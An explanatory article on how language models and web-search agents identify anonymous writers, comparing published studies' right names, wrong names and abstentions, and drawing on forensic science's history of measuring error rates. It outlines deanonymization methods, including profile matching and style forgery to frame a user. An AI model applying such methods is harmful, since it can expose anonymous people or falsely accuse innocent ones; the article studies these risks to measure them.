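# Measuring false attribution when AI agents name anonymous writers

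## How does a language model name an anonymous writer, and how can it be wrong?

Authorship attribution means working out who wrote a text that is unsigned or signed with a made-up name. People have long done this by hand. They compare the wording with writing by known authors, or follow up details the writer revealed, such as a job or home town. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now often do this in minutes, but they sometimes name the wrong person. An attribution is a system's statement that a particular person or account wrote a text, and it is false if that person or account did not write it.

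Kelsey Piper, a journalist with a large body of published work, ran a small test of this in April 2026. She gave three chatbots 125 words from an unpublished draft of a political column and asked each who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named Piper, while OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each named a different well-known writer. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, her article in The Argument, also describes tests on a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. Claude named her as the author of all of them, though it needed about 500 words of the novel. ChatGPT was right about the film review and the application essay and wrong about the rest, and Piper mentions no right answer from Gemini. To check whether her user account was giving her away, she had a friend run the tests on his computer, and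 Claude still named her.

Piper tested only her own prose, which is a small sample, and she is an easy writer to identify. Still, the same 125 words produced one correct attribution and two false ones, and a reader who did not already know the author would have had little basis for choosing among them.

### Memory, web search and matching

Piper's chatbots worked from memory. In this method, the model receives one text, with no web access or list of suspects, and answers from what it learned in training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested this on more than 18,000 texts, including peer reviews, Reddit comments and short stories. They chose texts that had never been public or that had appeared after the models' training data ended, so a model had to recognise the writer from other work rather than recall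 the text itself. It therefore matters how much of a writer's other work was in the training data, but AI companies do not publish that data. Desai and colleagues instead asked each model to rate its familiarity with a name from 0 to 3, and the ratings predicted fairly well whose writing the model would recognise.

A model can also search for the author. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used an agent, which is a model that works through many steps on its own, in this case by searching the web and reading the results. They gave the agent a summary of what a person had revealed in posts or in an interview, and it cross-checked what it found and either settled on a name or gave up. This method depends more on what is on the web than on what the model learned in training. For instance, a scientist who describes a project to an interviewer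 may have published a paper on it under their own name.

The remaining method is to match one profile against a fixed collection of others. In one experiment, Lermen and colleagues started from a person's LinkedIn profile and looked for the same person among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. A model summarizes each profile, a similarity search narrows the collection to a shortlist, and a model then picks the most likely candidate or none. Each choice has a confidence score, and whoever runs the system can set a minimum score below which it names nobody.

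In practice these routes overlap. An agent with a search engine can still draw on what it learned in training, and Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models have trained on Hacker News and Reddit.

### Style and content

Clues to a writer's identity can come from style, such as sentence structure, spelling, punctuation and the rate of small words like "of" and "but", or from content, such as mentions of an employer, a town, a research project or a favourite film. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, traditionally controls for shared subject matter, because two strangers who write about the same thing will use many of the same words. Lermen and colleagues instead rely mainly on content.

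When a model works from memory, it is harder to tell whether it uses topic or style. Desai and colleagues tested how often a model could name an author from topic alone, using 34 new research papers on language processing. They gave Claude Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, five keywords about each paper and asked for two researchers who work on that problem. It named a co-author for 12% of the papers. When they gave it the title and abstract instead of the keywords, it named one for 53%. When they gave it the full text and asked who wrote it, it named one for 76%. Style could explain the last increase, but a full paper also has much more content than its abstract, and the question had changed too.

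They also came at it from the other side, by having a model reword texts so as to hide the style and keep the meaning. On a set of private peer reviews, two models had named the right reviewer about 41% of the time, and after the rewording they managed about 15%. Stories and papers lost much less. So style seems to do a lot of the work for reviews, while for a paper the subject may be most of what a model needs. (Rewording can blur content as well, so this isn't a clean cut either.)

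A model's explanation for naming a writer doesn't show how it chose the name. ChatGPT told Piper that her application essay clearly came from someone who would grow up to explain complex policy ideas. She thinks the models invent such reasons after the fact. In a sample of explanations about peer reviews, Desai and colleagues found that a model with a search engine could find support for about 96% of the factual claims it could assess. Piper could still be right, because a claim can be true of the person named without having played any part in the choice.

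### Ten anonymous letters

The terms for scoring all this are easiest to see in an invented case. Suppose a trade magazine holds ten anonymous letters and wants a system to find their authors among the fifty members of a trade association. Each letter is a query, meaning one anonymous text or profile whose author the system has to find. The fifty members are the candidate pool, the set of people or accounts among whom it looks. Members wrote six of the letters, and those six queries are matchable. Outsiders wrote the other four, which are non-matchable: the true author is not in the pool, so any name the system picks from it will be false. The system may also name nobody, which is an abstention. Say the results look like this:

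| Letters | Number | Right name | Wrong name | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matchable (a member wrote it) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Non-matchable (an outsider wrote it) | 4 | none possible | 1 | 3 |

Recall is the share of matchable queries for which the system names the right person. Here it did so for three of six, so recall is 50%. Precision is the share of the names it gives that are right. The system gave five names and three were right, so precision is 60%.

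Both figures depend on the test's design and on how readily the system guesses. A closed-set test contains only matchable queries, while an open-set test also contains some non-matchable ones. Without the four outsiders' letters, the test would be closed-set. Recall would stay at 50%, but precision would rise to 75% (three of the four names would be correct), even though the system behaved no differently. Most of the matching experiments by Lermen and colleagues are closed-set, which they call a best-case scenario.

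Now suppose the outsiders' letters are back in the set and the system may not abstain. Suppose also that of its two extra guesses on members' letters, one is right and one is wrong. Recall rises to 67%, so a report that gave only recall would show an improvement, but false attributions rise from two to six and precision falls to 40%.

The magazine can list everyone in its pool, but nobody can do this for a model or an agent. When a model works from memory, the pool is effectively everyone whose writing it has learned well enough to recognise, and for an agent it is everyone who has left enough information online to be identified. Someone with a real anonymous text therefore usually cannot tell whether the query is matchable.

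### The ways a name can be wrong

A system can name the wrong person even when it could have named the right one. ChatGPT and Gemini very probably did this with Piper's column, since her published work is all over the web and their developers are unlikely to have missed it. Because the right answer was available, a better model might well avoid the error, as Claude did. The false match rate counts these errors.

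Ranking candidates better doesn't help when the author isn't among them. Piper also tried passages by friends who publish little under their own names, with their permission in at least one case. Claude failed to name the friends and named other people instead. Given things that one friend had said in a group chat, it named two other members of the chat, one of them Piper. It attributed a second friend's writing to a third. The only right response to such a query is to abstain, and a separate measure, the false positive identification rate, tracks how often a system names someone instead.

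The names it gave were also far from random. Piper's explanation is that people pick up habits of style from the people they spend time with. If so, a false attribution will tend to name someone who shares the true author's friends, interests and turns of phrase, and whom an onlooker would find easy to suspect.

Some names cannot be verified. Anthropic had released partly redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI, and Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of them. It named 11 people. The researchers had no answer key, so they compared each name with the transcript by hand. They found that two did not fit and judged the other nine correct, but they say that the exact accuracy "cannot be fully verified". A person can fit everything in a transcript and still not be the one who gave the interview. Outside a test, there is normally no answer key, because anyone who already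 knew the author would have no reason to ask.

Asking a model the same question several times helps a little in spotting wrong names. Desai and colleagues gave one model the same Reddit comments five times and found that when its answer changed, it usually went from one wrong name to another. A changing answer therefore suggests an error, but a consistent answer may also be wrong. Even a correct name can come from somewhere other than the text. In an early run, a program that Desai and colleagues were using quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that the account holder had written. An evaluation that missed this would have credited the model with recognising the writer's prose when it had seen the email address.

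### Who bears the cost

People made false attributions, and acted on them, well before language models could. In September 2018 the *New York Times* ran an anonymous essay by a senior official who was working against President Donald Trump from within his administration. The same author's book, *A Warning*, followed in November 2019. Some people in the White House wrongly suspected Victoria Coates, the deputy national security adviser, of being the author.

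Both sorts of clue pointed to Coates. The Independent's *Top Trump adviser had colleague exiled from White House after alleging she was Anonymous*, which draws on reporting by Politico, describes a 15-page memo from December 2019. Without naming Coates, the memo described the anonymous author in terms that fitted her: a woman with several children, an experienced writer, an expert on the Middle East. The next spring, Sperry (2020) reported in RealClearInvestigations that White House investigators had used forensic linguistics to conclude that Coates was the author. They would not share the details, so Sperry made his own comparison. He found that Coates and the anonymous author both liked "clear-eyed", "albeit" and "currying favor", and had both used the word "sextant". He granted that no single example was conclusive and that some of the shared traits were common in foreign policy writing.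 But he compared the anonymous author only with Coates, so a reader cannot tell how many other officials would have matched just as well.

Coates called the allegation "utterly false" in a statement to Axios' *First look* (2020). In October 2020 Miles Taylor, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, said he was the author, and the newspaper and the book's publisher confirmed it.

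By then Coates had been out of the White House for eight months. Officials told CNN, in a report KVIA carried as *Without proof, Trump's top trade adviser pushed that now-departed NSC official was Anonymous*, that the rumour had made her workplace untenable and that she had looked for a way out, which led to her move to the Energy Department. The book's publishers had already denied that she was the author, but this did little to help her. Officials disagreed about how much the rumour had to do with the move. One later told Politico there was no question that the memo had got her fired. Another, quoted anonymously in *Amid 'Anonymous' fallout, National Security Council adviser reassigned* (Colvin, 2020), insisted that the move had nothing to do with the speculation and had been in preparation for weeks.

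Coates was at least a senior official whose denial made the news. Piper expects companies to soon paste former employees' anonymous reviews into a chatbot to learn who wrote them. If the chatbot names the wrong ex-employee, that person may lose a reference and never hear why, while the mistake may protect the true author. The person wrongly named neither took the risk of posting the review nor chose to ask who wrote it, and has no easy way to prove they didn't write it.

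This harm is easy to leave out of an evaluation because it falls on someone who is neither the system's user nor its target. Lermen and colleagues list the harms that their research could contribute to, including stalking, surveillance and the exposure of activists, but not harm to people whom a system names wrongly. They report many of their results at 90% precision, which means that a system that gives ten thousand names makes a thousand false attributions.

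## How often do current systems name the right person, and how often the wrong one?

Precision is the share of names that are right, but it doesn't measure how often a system names anybody. To judge a test, a reader needs the number of right names, wrong names and abstentions. Only some published studies report all three.

### Agents that can give up

Lermen and colleagues' largest test of their web-search agent used 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. They summarized each user's posts, removed names, links and handles, and gave the agent the rest. It named the right person for 226 users, the wrong person for 25 and nobody for 86. That makes 337, and the paper does not account for the last user. Recall was 67%, and precision was 90%, with a 95% interval of 86% to 93%. Such an interval is the range of true rates that would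 fit the result reasonably well, and it is wider for smaller tests.

Lermen and colleagues also ran the agent on two much smaller groups from Reddit. One was 25 people who post in academic forums under usernames that contain their real names. The agent got 13 right and 5 wrong, and abstained on 7. The other was 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn address in a software careers forum to get feedback on a résumé. The agent got 9 right and 1 wrong, and abstained on 26. The researchers think recall was lower in the second group because many of those users wrote only generic things about software jobs, with no employer or project to search for.

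These samples are too small to show whether academics run a higher risk of false attribution than job seekers, even though the agent had more to go on with academics and guessed more freely. Five wrong names out of 18 for the academics give an interval of roughly 13% to 51%. One wrong name out of ten for the job seekers gives 2% to 40%, so the two ranges overlap from 13% to 40%.

Another small test uses the 125 interviews with scientists that Anthropic released, and three teams have now tried it. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the interviews and counted 9 right, 2 wrong and 22 abstentions. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had earlier tried the 24 that seemed to mention published work. Li's system searched for the publication each scientist was describing and rated every candidate from "very low" to "very high". Seven interviews produced a "very high" match, and Li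 accepted six of these after checking them by hand.

In the seventh case, the scientist's project was probably still under review, so there was no publication to find, and the system gave its top rating to papers by a largely overlapping group of authors. Li did not count this as a success. Calling it a false attribution may be harsh, because the interviewee could well be among those authors, but the system gave its highest rating to a match that could not have been correct. Li's six successes are matches to a paper, and a paper with several authors only narrows the list of candidates, while a single-authored work, such as a dissertation, identifies the scientist outright.

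The third team, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), also confirmed six identities in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They could not tell whether these were the same six people as Li's, because neither team disclosed names. All three teams graded their own matches. If they compared lists in private, any disagreement would expose an error, but the comparison could miss a mistake that two agents shared because they found the same plausible paper.

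### A model told to give its best answer

Desai and colleagues ran by far the largest test, with models that worked from memory. Their main set was 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote them had ever been public. One of the researchers had access to that record because they had been a program co-chair of the conference. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. These figures allow for abbreviated first names and missing middle names. With exact matching, Fable's score falls to 50%.

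The other headline result comes from Reddit, where Fable named the right username for 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over a year. That figure is based on 165 comments and has an interval of about 61% to 75%. For users with 1 to 50 posts, the largest group, Fable was right 13% of the time. Over all 1,258 comments it was right 31% of the time, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, which had come out less than two months earlier. Active users raise this average because they supply more of the comments. Fable identified 26% of the users at least once.

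Most of the other 45% of the ICML reviews must have been attributed to the wrong person, because Desai and colleagues had told the models to give their best answer even when unsure. They report that Fable named nobody for 6.9% of documents, but give no separate figure for ICML. If the rate was similar there, Fable named the wrong person for about 38% of the reviews, or some 5,700, which would be two wrong names for every three right ones.

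A side experiment in their appendix gives counts. They showed Fable 500 published peer reviews and 500 Reddit comments, once with each of two prompts. The main prompt asked for a best guess at the author and the evidence behind it, while the other simply asked who the author was.

On the peer reviews, the plain question produced 128 right names and 166 wrong ones. The demand for a best guess produced 134 right and 308 wrong, which is 6 more right names and 142 more wrong ones. On the Reddit comments, the demand added 24 right names and 160 wrong ones. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the demand may not explain the whole gap, but it is hard to see what else would turn so many abstentions into wrong names and so few into right ones. In 68 of its 77 refusals to name a Reddit user in reply to the plain question, Fable cited the harm of naming the wrong person.

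Both samples contain a larger share of writers whom Fable knows well than the full sets do, so its record on the full sets is probably worse. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 770 of the 1,559 published peer reviews in the full set as AI-generated. Fable named the right reviewer for 3.5% of those and for 39% of the rest. The person who signed a flagged review may not have written its sentences, in which case the style would identify no one or suggest the wrong person.

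### The counts side by side

The table lists the tests for which all three counts exist. The brackets show 95% intervals, calculated from the counts by Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

| Test | Queries | Right | Wrong | Named nobody | Right, as a share of queries | Wrong, as a share of names given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 67% (62–72) | 10% (7–14) |
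| Lermen and colleagues, Reddit academics | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 52% (33–70) | 28% (13–51) |
| Lermen and colleagues, Reddit career posters | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 25% (14–41) | 10% (2–40) |
| Lermen and colleagues, interviews, judged by hand | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 27% (15–44) | 18% (5–48) |
| Li, interviews, judged by hand | 24 | 6 | 1 | 17 | 25% (12–45) | 14% (3–51) |
| Desai and colleagues, peer reviews, plain question | 500 | 128 | 166 | 206 | 26% (22–30) | 56% (51–62) |
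| Desai and colleagues, peer reviews, best guess | 500 | 134 | 308 | 58 | 27% (23–31) | 70% (65–74) |
| Desai and colleagues, Reddit comments, plain question | 500 | 157 | 139 | 204 | 31% (27–36) | 47% (41–53) |
| Desai and colleagues, Reddit comments, best guess | 500 | 181 | 299 | 20 | 36% (32–41) | 62% (58–67) |

These results can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests were too different. The web agent worked from a summary of everything a person had posted, and most of those people had not hidden who they were. Fable had a single text and could not look anything up. Fable is also newer by most of a year, and nobody has published a rerun of the web-agent tests with models of its generation.

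The table shows that systems with similar success rates can differ widely in how often they name the wrong person. The agent named the right person for 67% of Hacker News users, and Fable did so for 69% of comments by very active Redditors. But the agent named the wrong person for 7% of users, while Fable probably did so for most of the 31% of comments it missed, which could be four times as many false attributions per query.

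We can conclude very little from the four small tests, even together. Pooled, they contain 9 wrong names out of 46, which gives an interval of 11% to 33%. The real uncertainty is greater, because two of the tests drew on the same interviews.

### When the researchers choose the error rate

In their matching experiments, Lermen and colleagues instead set the minimum confidence score so that a chosen share of the names is right, then report how many people the system still finds. Starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles, the system found the right Hacker News account for 54% at 90% precision (interval 51% to 57%) and for 45% at 99% precision (42% to 48%).

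The looser setting produces about 535 right names and 59 wrong ones, while the stricter setting produces 445 right names and 4 or 5 wrong ones. The stricter setting therefore misses 90 correct matches but avoids about 55 false ones. That looks like a loss to someone who wants to find as many accounts as possible, but it benefits the 55 or so people who would otherwise be falsely matched.

A harder experiment split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users by forum and tested whether the system could match the two halves of each user's activity using only what they had written about films. At 90% precision, it correctly matched 8.5% of the users, about 830 people, and made about 90 wrong matches. At 99% precision, it correctly matched 2.8% and made about three wrong matches.

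The researchers chose the level of precision in these experiments and used the correct answers to find the minimum score that produced it. Anyone without those answers must guess where to set the minimum, so the reported precision doesn't measure how often such a system errs when someone else runs it.

### Studies that count only successes

Ko and colleagues built a benchmark, InferLink, from 60 pairs of small invented tables. In each pair, one table identifies people and the other holds anonymous records. Each table has ten records, and exactly one person appears in both. Each pair comes with three versions of the request, for 180 cases. When asked to find the person who appeared in both tables, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 51 of 60 cases and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 in 55. When asked an ordinary business question that did not call for anyone's identity, Claude still linked the right person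 in 46 cases and GPT-5 in 8.

The paper does not give the number of wrong links. It gives refusal rates, but subtracting successes and refusals from the total would not yield the number of wrong links, because a case can count as both. A case is a success if the right person comes up at any point in the conversation, even if the model also refuses at some point. In one set of 20 cases, Claude has 20 successes and one refusal. A third model, o4-mini, never refused to look for the overlap and still failed about half the time. Ko and colleagues put these failures down to missed clues or the wrong choice of candidate. Only the wrong choice of candidate is a false attribution, and they do not say how often each occurred.

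Ko and colleagues' work on real data also doesn't show how often the agent accuses the wrong person. They gave an agent 40 search histories from a set that the internet company AOL released in 2006, and confirmed 10 identities. They confirmed one more from 30 conversations with ChatGPT. The remaining cases might be abstentions, wrong names, or right names that nobody could confirm. Ko and colleagues counted only confirmed cases because they lacked a full answer key, which is reasonable for showing that a risk exists.

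Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, had an answer key but used scores that don't show how often the agent named the wrong person. Their agent, which runs on OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, measures features such as sentence length and vocabulary and has the model compare them. In one experiment, it had to pick out a journalist's articles from a set in which half were by other people. It scored up to 0.827 on F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only when both are. On the usual definition of F1, an agent could get that score by finding about 70% of the journalist's articles and attributing no one else's to the journalist, or by finding all of them and also wrongly attributing 42% of the other people's articles to the journalist.

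In a second experiment, the agent had to name the author of a news article without being given any candidates. It used web search and the model's own knowledge to draw up lists of 20 candidates, which included the true author for 1.2% of 1,000 articles. The full system never named the right author from these lists. With a prepared database of journalists and their articles, its first choice was right 7.8% of the time. Zhang and Zhang don't mention abstentions. If the agent always returned at least one name, about 92% of its first choices were false attributions.

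### Who gets wrongly named

None of these studies breaks down its false attributions by the kind of person named, so it is still unknown whether they fall mainly on well-known writers. Desai and colleagues have thousands of wrong names and already ask models to rate how familiar a name is, so they could compare the ratings of the people wrongly named with those of the true authors.

A model working from memory can only give a name it has learned or invent one, so it probably favours well-known writers. In the short-story test, Fable identified the author of all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book review site, and of 3 of the 71 stories by writers with no profile there. The mistakes therefore arise mostly when the true author is obscure, and the model is likely to name someone better known. The two chatbots that misattributed Kelsey Piper's column fit this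 pattern, since both named well-known writers. Her friends' texts fit it less well, because Claude attributed some of them to other friends.

The closest available measurement uses texts written by AI models, not people. Desai and colleagues asked Fable which company's model had written each of 2,542 texts, from 34 models by 11 companies. About three quarters of its false attributions went to OpenAI or Anthropic. It was right 39% of the time when it named OpenAI and 79% of the time when it named one of the eight smaller companies. Part of the reason is that Fable falls back on familiar names. But some newer models also write like Claude or GPT, and their developers reportedly trained them on those models' output. Both causes could lead to errors with human writers too. A system could wrongly name a famous writer because the name is familiar, or a friend or student of the real author because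 the two write alike. Still, a test with 11 companies is a poor substitute for one that covers everyone who writes online.

When a system must choose from a list of candidates, only people on the list can be wrongly named. Desai and colleagues told Fable to choose from the 3,672 names on ICML's public list of reviewers, and its success rate on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. But reviewers who had opted out of the list had written about 16% of the sample, or roughly 318 reviews. For those reviews, any name from the list would falsely identify someone who had agreed to be listed.

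Some people may also be repeatedly named as the author of the same text they didn't write. When Desai and colleagues repeated their Reddit test five times, Fable gave the same answer every time for 404 of 1,240 comments, and 94 of those answers were wrong.

Someone can also cause a false attribution on purpose. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of 565 Reddit users, given only each person's username and forum, and then asked it who had written them. It named the imitated user at least once for 74 of the 166 users it had rated as familiar and recognised from their real comments, and for none of the 149 it had neither rated as familiar nor recognised. At least with this kind of forgery, the people at risk are those whose writing the model can already recognise.

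## Why did forensic science have to measure its error rates, and what did it find?

Most of the AI studies above were designed to show that a model can find the right person, and some did not count how often it named the wrong one. Forensic science had much the same problem for most of the twentieth century. A forensic examiner takes a trace from an unknown source, such as a smudged fingerprint or a fired bullet, and decides whether it came from a particular finger or gun. Examiners testified about such matches for decades, some telling juries that they were never wrong, before anyone had properly measured their error rates.

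In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which advised Barack Obama, published a report on forensic science in criminal courts. It cited examiners who had called themselves "100 percent certain" or put their error rate at "zero", "essentially zero" or "negligible". In 2009 the chief of the FBI's firearms unit wrote that a qualified examiner "will rarely if ever commit a false-positive error", that is, wrongly declare a match between samples from different sources.

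Examiners may well have believed it. They don't usually learn after a trial whether a match was correct, and a false match that helps to convict someone looks like a success. They also believed that every finger and every gun leaves unique marks. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that a person with a microscope can tell the marks apart. Similarly, even if everyone has their own writing style, that doesn't show that a system can recognize it in 125 words. The firearms examiners' professional association told its members to declare a match when two sets of marks were in "sufficient agreement". PCAST pointed out that this standard was circular, because the association defined "sufficient agreement" as the examiner being convinced that a different origin was extremely unlikely.

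DNA profiling gave courts a way to check other forensic evidence. By 2016, DNA tests on old evidence had cleared 342 defendants. In many of those cases, a forensic witness had wrongly told the jury that a hair, bullet or bite mark tied the defendant to the crime with a high degree of certainty. In 2002, the FBI used DNA to recheck hairs that its own examiners had compared under a microscope. In 9 of the 80 cases where the examiners had found the hairs indistinguishable, the hairs came from different people. In 2004, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to the wrong man, who was detained. A review committee attributed the error partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to find support for what one already suspects.

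### What the 2009 and 2016 reports asked for

Congress had meanwhile asked for a review of the whole field. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, published it in 2009 as *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. Its committee found that much of the forensic evidence in criminal trials, including bite marks and firearms, had no meaningful validation and no established error rate. The committee made an exception only for nuclear DNA analysis. It also rejected claims of zero error, because every laboratory test is sometimes wrong.

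Someone who makes no mistakes in 300 independent tests could still have a true error rate as high as about 1 in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level.

PCAST turned the criticism into two tests. The first, foundational validity, applies to the method. Studies must have shown that it is repeatable (the same examiner reaches the same answer again), reproducible (other examiners reach it too) and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended use. The second, validity as applied, concerns the particular case. The examiner must have shown that they can use the method reliably, must have done so in this case, and must claim no more in court than the studies support. The samples in those studies must also resemble the ones in the case. Fingerprint comparison could work well in general and still prove little about a print of much poorer quality than any that researchers had tested.

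PCAST accepted only black-box studies as evidence of foundational validity for methods that rely on human judgement. In a black-box study, researchers give many examiners samples whose origin the researchers know, and record only the examiners' conclusions. PCAST wanted more than one such study of each method, by different groups. It did not accept experience, certification or professional consensus as a substitute.

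Firearms examiners did have studies, but many were badly designed. In the closed-set versions, an examiner received some bullets and a set of test shots from several guns, and the right gun was always among them, so the examiner could use one answer to work out the next. The director of the military's forensic laboratory compared this to solving a Sudoku. In an addendum to its report, PCAST (2017) said that closed-set studies had understated the rates of both false positives and inconclusives by more than a hundredfold. Lermen and colleagues' experiments are also closed-set, but their system can't use one answer to work out another because it handles each query separately.

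### Two black-box studies

The FBI had begun testing fingerprint examiners before PCAST criticized the field. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, tested 169 examiners for the FBI and Noblis, a research contractor. Each examiner compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744, of which 520 came from the same finger and 224 did not. Examiners could also reject a print as unusable or call a comparison inconclusive.

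In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, the examiners declared six false matches, or about 0.1%. Five examiners made these errors, and no two made the same one. False exclusions were much more common, at 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger. Although 65% of the examiners had said they knew of no false exclusions they had made since training, 85% made at least one in the study, so experience had evidently not taught them their own error rate.

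For firearms, PCAST found only one study with a suitable design. Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues ran it at the Ames Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory in Iowa, and reported it in *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (2014). They used cartridge cases, which a pistol ejects when it fires, from 25 new pistols of one model. Each examiner received 15 packets and had to decide for each one whether a questioned case came from the same pistol as three others. The examiners didn't know that in ten of the packets it came from a different pistol.

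The 218 examiners who answered made 22 false matches in 2,178 comparisons, or 1.0%. Five of them made 20 of the 22 and were wrong on about four packets in ten. Most examiners made no false matches, so few had an error rate near the average. Because the errors were so concentrated, Baldwin and colleagues give a wide uncertainty interval, from 0.4% to 2.3%.

A second Ames study, this time with the FBI, followed PCAST's report. Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021) had 173 volunteers compare both bullets and cartridge cases from three types of firearm, and 8,640 of the comparisons tested accuracy.

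| Study | Examiners | Material | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulery and colleagues | 169 | Fingerprints | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Baldwin and colleagues | 218 | Cartridge cases | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Chumbley and colleagues | 173 | Bullets | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Chumbley and colleagues | 173 | Cartridge cases | 0.9% | 1.9% |

PCAST's own figures are higher because it left out inconclusive answers and stressed the upper end of the uncertainty. Inconclusive answers made up a third of Baldwin and colleagues' non-matching comparisons, and how to score them is disputed. On PCAST's basis, the false positive rate for cartridge cases was 1 in 66 and could be as high as 1 in 46. For fingerprints, it could be as high as 1 in 306 in the FBI study and 1 in 18 in a study by another crime laboratory. PCAST judged that fingerprint comparison was foundationally valid, though with more errors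 than many jurors would expect. Firearms comparison did not meet that standard in 2016 because it had only Baldwin and colleagues' study to support it.

### Why the true rates may differ

These estimates were much better than a claim of "zero" error, but they all came from people who knew they were being tested. PCAST warned that fingerprint examiners might therefore make more errors in real casework. Ulery and colleagues agreed that the ideal study would hide the test among ordinary cases, but they thought it would be hard to arrange, especially where examiners handle physical evidence with a documented chain of custody.

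The researchers also could not draw a random sample, because nobody has a list of all the fingerprint examiners in the United States. Most of the 169 examiners who took part volunteered, and employers encouraged or required the rest. If confident and careful examiners are more willing to volunteer, the measured error rates will be lower than the profession's actual rates.

Some volunteers also drop out. Baldwin and colleagues sent materials to 284 examiners and got results from 218, so 66, nearly a quarter, are missing. If five of the 66 would have done as badly as the five worst examiners who answered, and the other 61 would have made no false matches, the overall false-match rate would rise from 1.0% to about 1.5%. If none of the 66 would have made any false matches, it would fall to 0.8%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and a larger study with the same dropout rate would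 have the same problem.

The choice of non-matching samples matters at least as much. A whorl is easy to tell from an arch, so a study full of obviously different fingerprints will have a very low error rate. Ulery and colleagues guarded against this by searching an FBI database covering more than 58 million people for non-matching prints that looked very similar. Baldwin and colleagues used one model of pistol and one type of ammunition, which ruled out the easiest exclusions. But they couldn't say whether their pistol made the task easier or harder than others would. Before the study, some people had suggested that one popular brand would be too easy and some cheaper ones too hard.

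There is also reason to expect fewer errors in real cases, because laboratories often have a second examiner check a match, a step Baldwin and colleagues told participants to skip. In the fingerprint study, a second examiner who didn't know the first one's answer would have caught all six false matches. The check only helps if the second examiner doesn't know that answer, because one who does is open to the same confirmation bias that contributed to the Madrid error.

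### Replies from the Justice Department and practitioners

On the day PCAST's report came out, the Justice Department complained that the report had overlooked "numerous published research studies" that seemed to meet PCAST's criteria. PCAST asked for them. It went through more than 400 papers that 26 respondents had suggested, most of which it had already seen. In December 2016, the department told PCAST that there were no further studies to consider.

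Many forensic organisations argued that they could establish validity without black-box tests, through research on how features vary, training and accreditation, or experience. One committee of fingerprint specialists compared forensic work to medicine, where doctors often rely on judgement when evidence is lacking. PCAST pointed out that a doctor acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that none of the respondents had named another way to find out how often examiners are wrong.

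The same committee argued more persuasively that if every grant went to black-box studies, little money would remain for turning fingerprint comparison into an objective method that depends less on judgement. PCAST accepted this argument for fingerprints, which had already been tested in black-box studies, but not for methods with no measured error rate.

The department made a different argument in 2021. Grant (2022), in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, summarizes its reply as saying that science has no single way to validate a method, and that a method has no single error rate because the rate depends on things like the quality of the print. Later research supports the second claim. Hicklin, Parks and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners*, had 49 examiners make 3,156 comparisons. The results differed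 so much between gun models and between examiners that they advise against quoting overall rates. This variation is a reason to measure a separate rate for each set of conditions, and it doesn't justify an examiner in quoting no rate at all.

### A murder case in Maryland

This dispute decided the outcome of an appeal in *Abruquah v. State* (2023). At a murder trial, a firearms examiner had testified without qualification that bullets from the scene came from the defendant's revolver. The Supreme Court of Maryland ruled 4–3 that the trial judge should not have allowed this testimony, and it ordered a new trial. The majority reviewed the black-box studies, including both from the Ames Laboratory, and concluded that they did not support the examiner's unqualified claim. Under the ruling, an examiner could still testify that the marks on the bullets were consistent with that gun.

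So the court still allowed firearms comparison but limited the claim to what the research could support, which is close to PCAST's idea of validity as applied. The ruling binds only Maryland's courts, and the narrow vote shows that judges can read the same studies differently.

### Authorship evidence has further to go

PCAST did not consider authorship analysis, and Grant, a forensic linguist, thinks his field has been "uninterested or resistant to true validation studies". His first example is his own work on a 2004 case, in which London police had a terrorism suspect in custody and forty hours to show that he had written a particular document of about thirty pages. Grant put together a small team that afternoon. They had no agreed procedure for choosing which features of the writing to compare, and no validation of the features they chose. He now believes he had compromised the analysis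 before it began.

Computers have improved matters since, but less than one might hope. Research groups regularly test their software on shared sets of texts in competitions called PAN. Grant values these competitions but doesn't accept them as forensic validation, because the texts and tasks aren't like those in real cases, which sometimes depend on a single text message. He would prefer linguists to publish step-by-step protocols for particular types of case and then test how often a group of experts makes errors when following them.

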